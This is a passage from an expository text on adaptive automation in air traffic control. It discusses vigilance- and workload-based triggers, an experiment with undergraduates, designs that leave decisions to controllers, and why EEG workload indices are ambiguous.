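Reducing automation when vigilance falls also has a drawback, because it gives more work to someone who may not be ready for it. In the experiment with 204 undergraduates, those whose automation had been resolving conflicts took 12 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed. If traffic suddenly builds up after a long quiet spell, the two kinds of trigger could even have opposite effects, with the workload index increasing automation while the vigilance index still reduces it.

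It would be safer to take routine work, such as passing aircraft to the next sector, away from controllers during busy periods so that they have more time for checking. Traffic forecasts could also trigger support ten minutes before a rush, while controllers still have time to examine the advice. IJtsma and colleagues favor displays that help controllers understand the traffic but leave every decision to them, or systems that let controllers choose the level of support.

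An EEG workload index is as ambiguous as a NASA-TLX score, because it may fall when a controller stops checking advice. A system designed only to lower the index would then record the drop as a success, and the air navigation service provider might conclude that the controller could handle more traffic.
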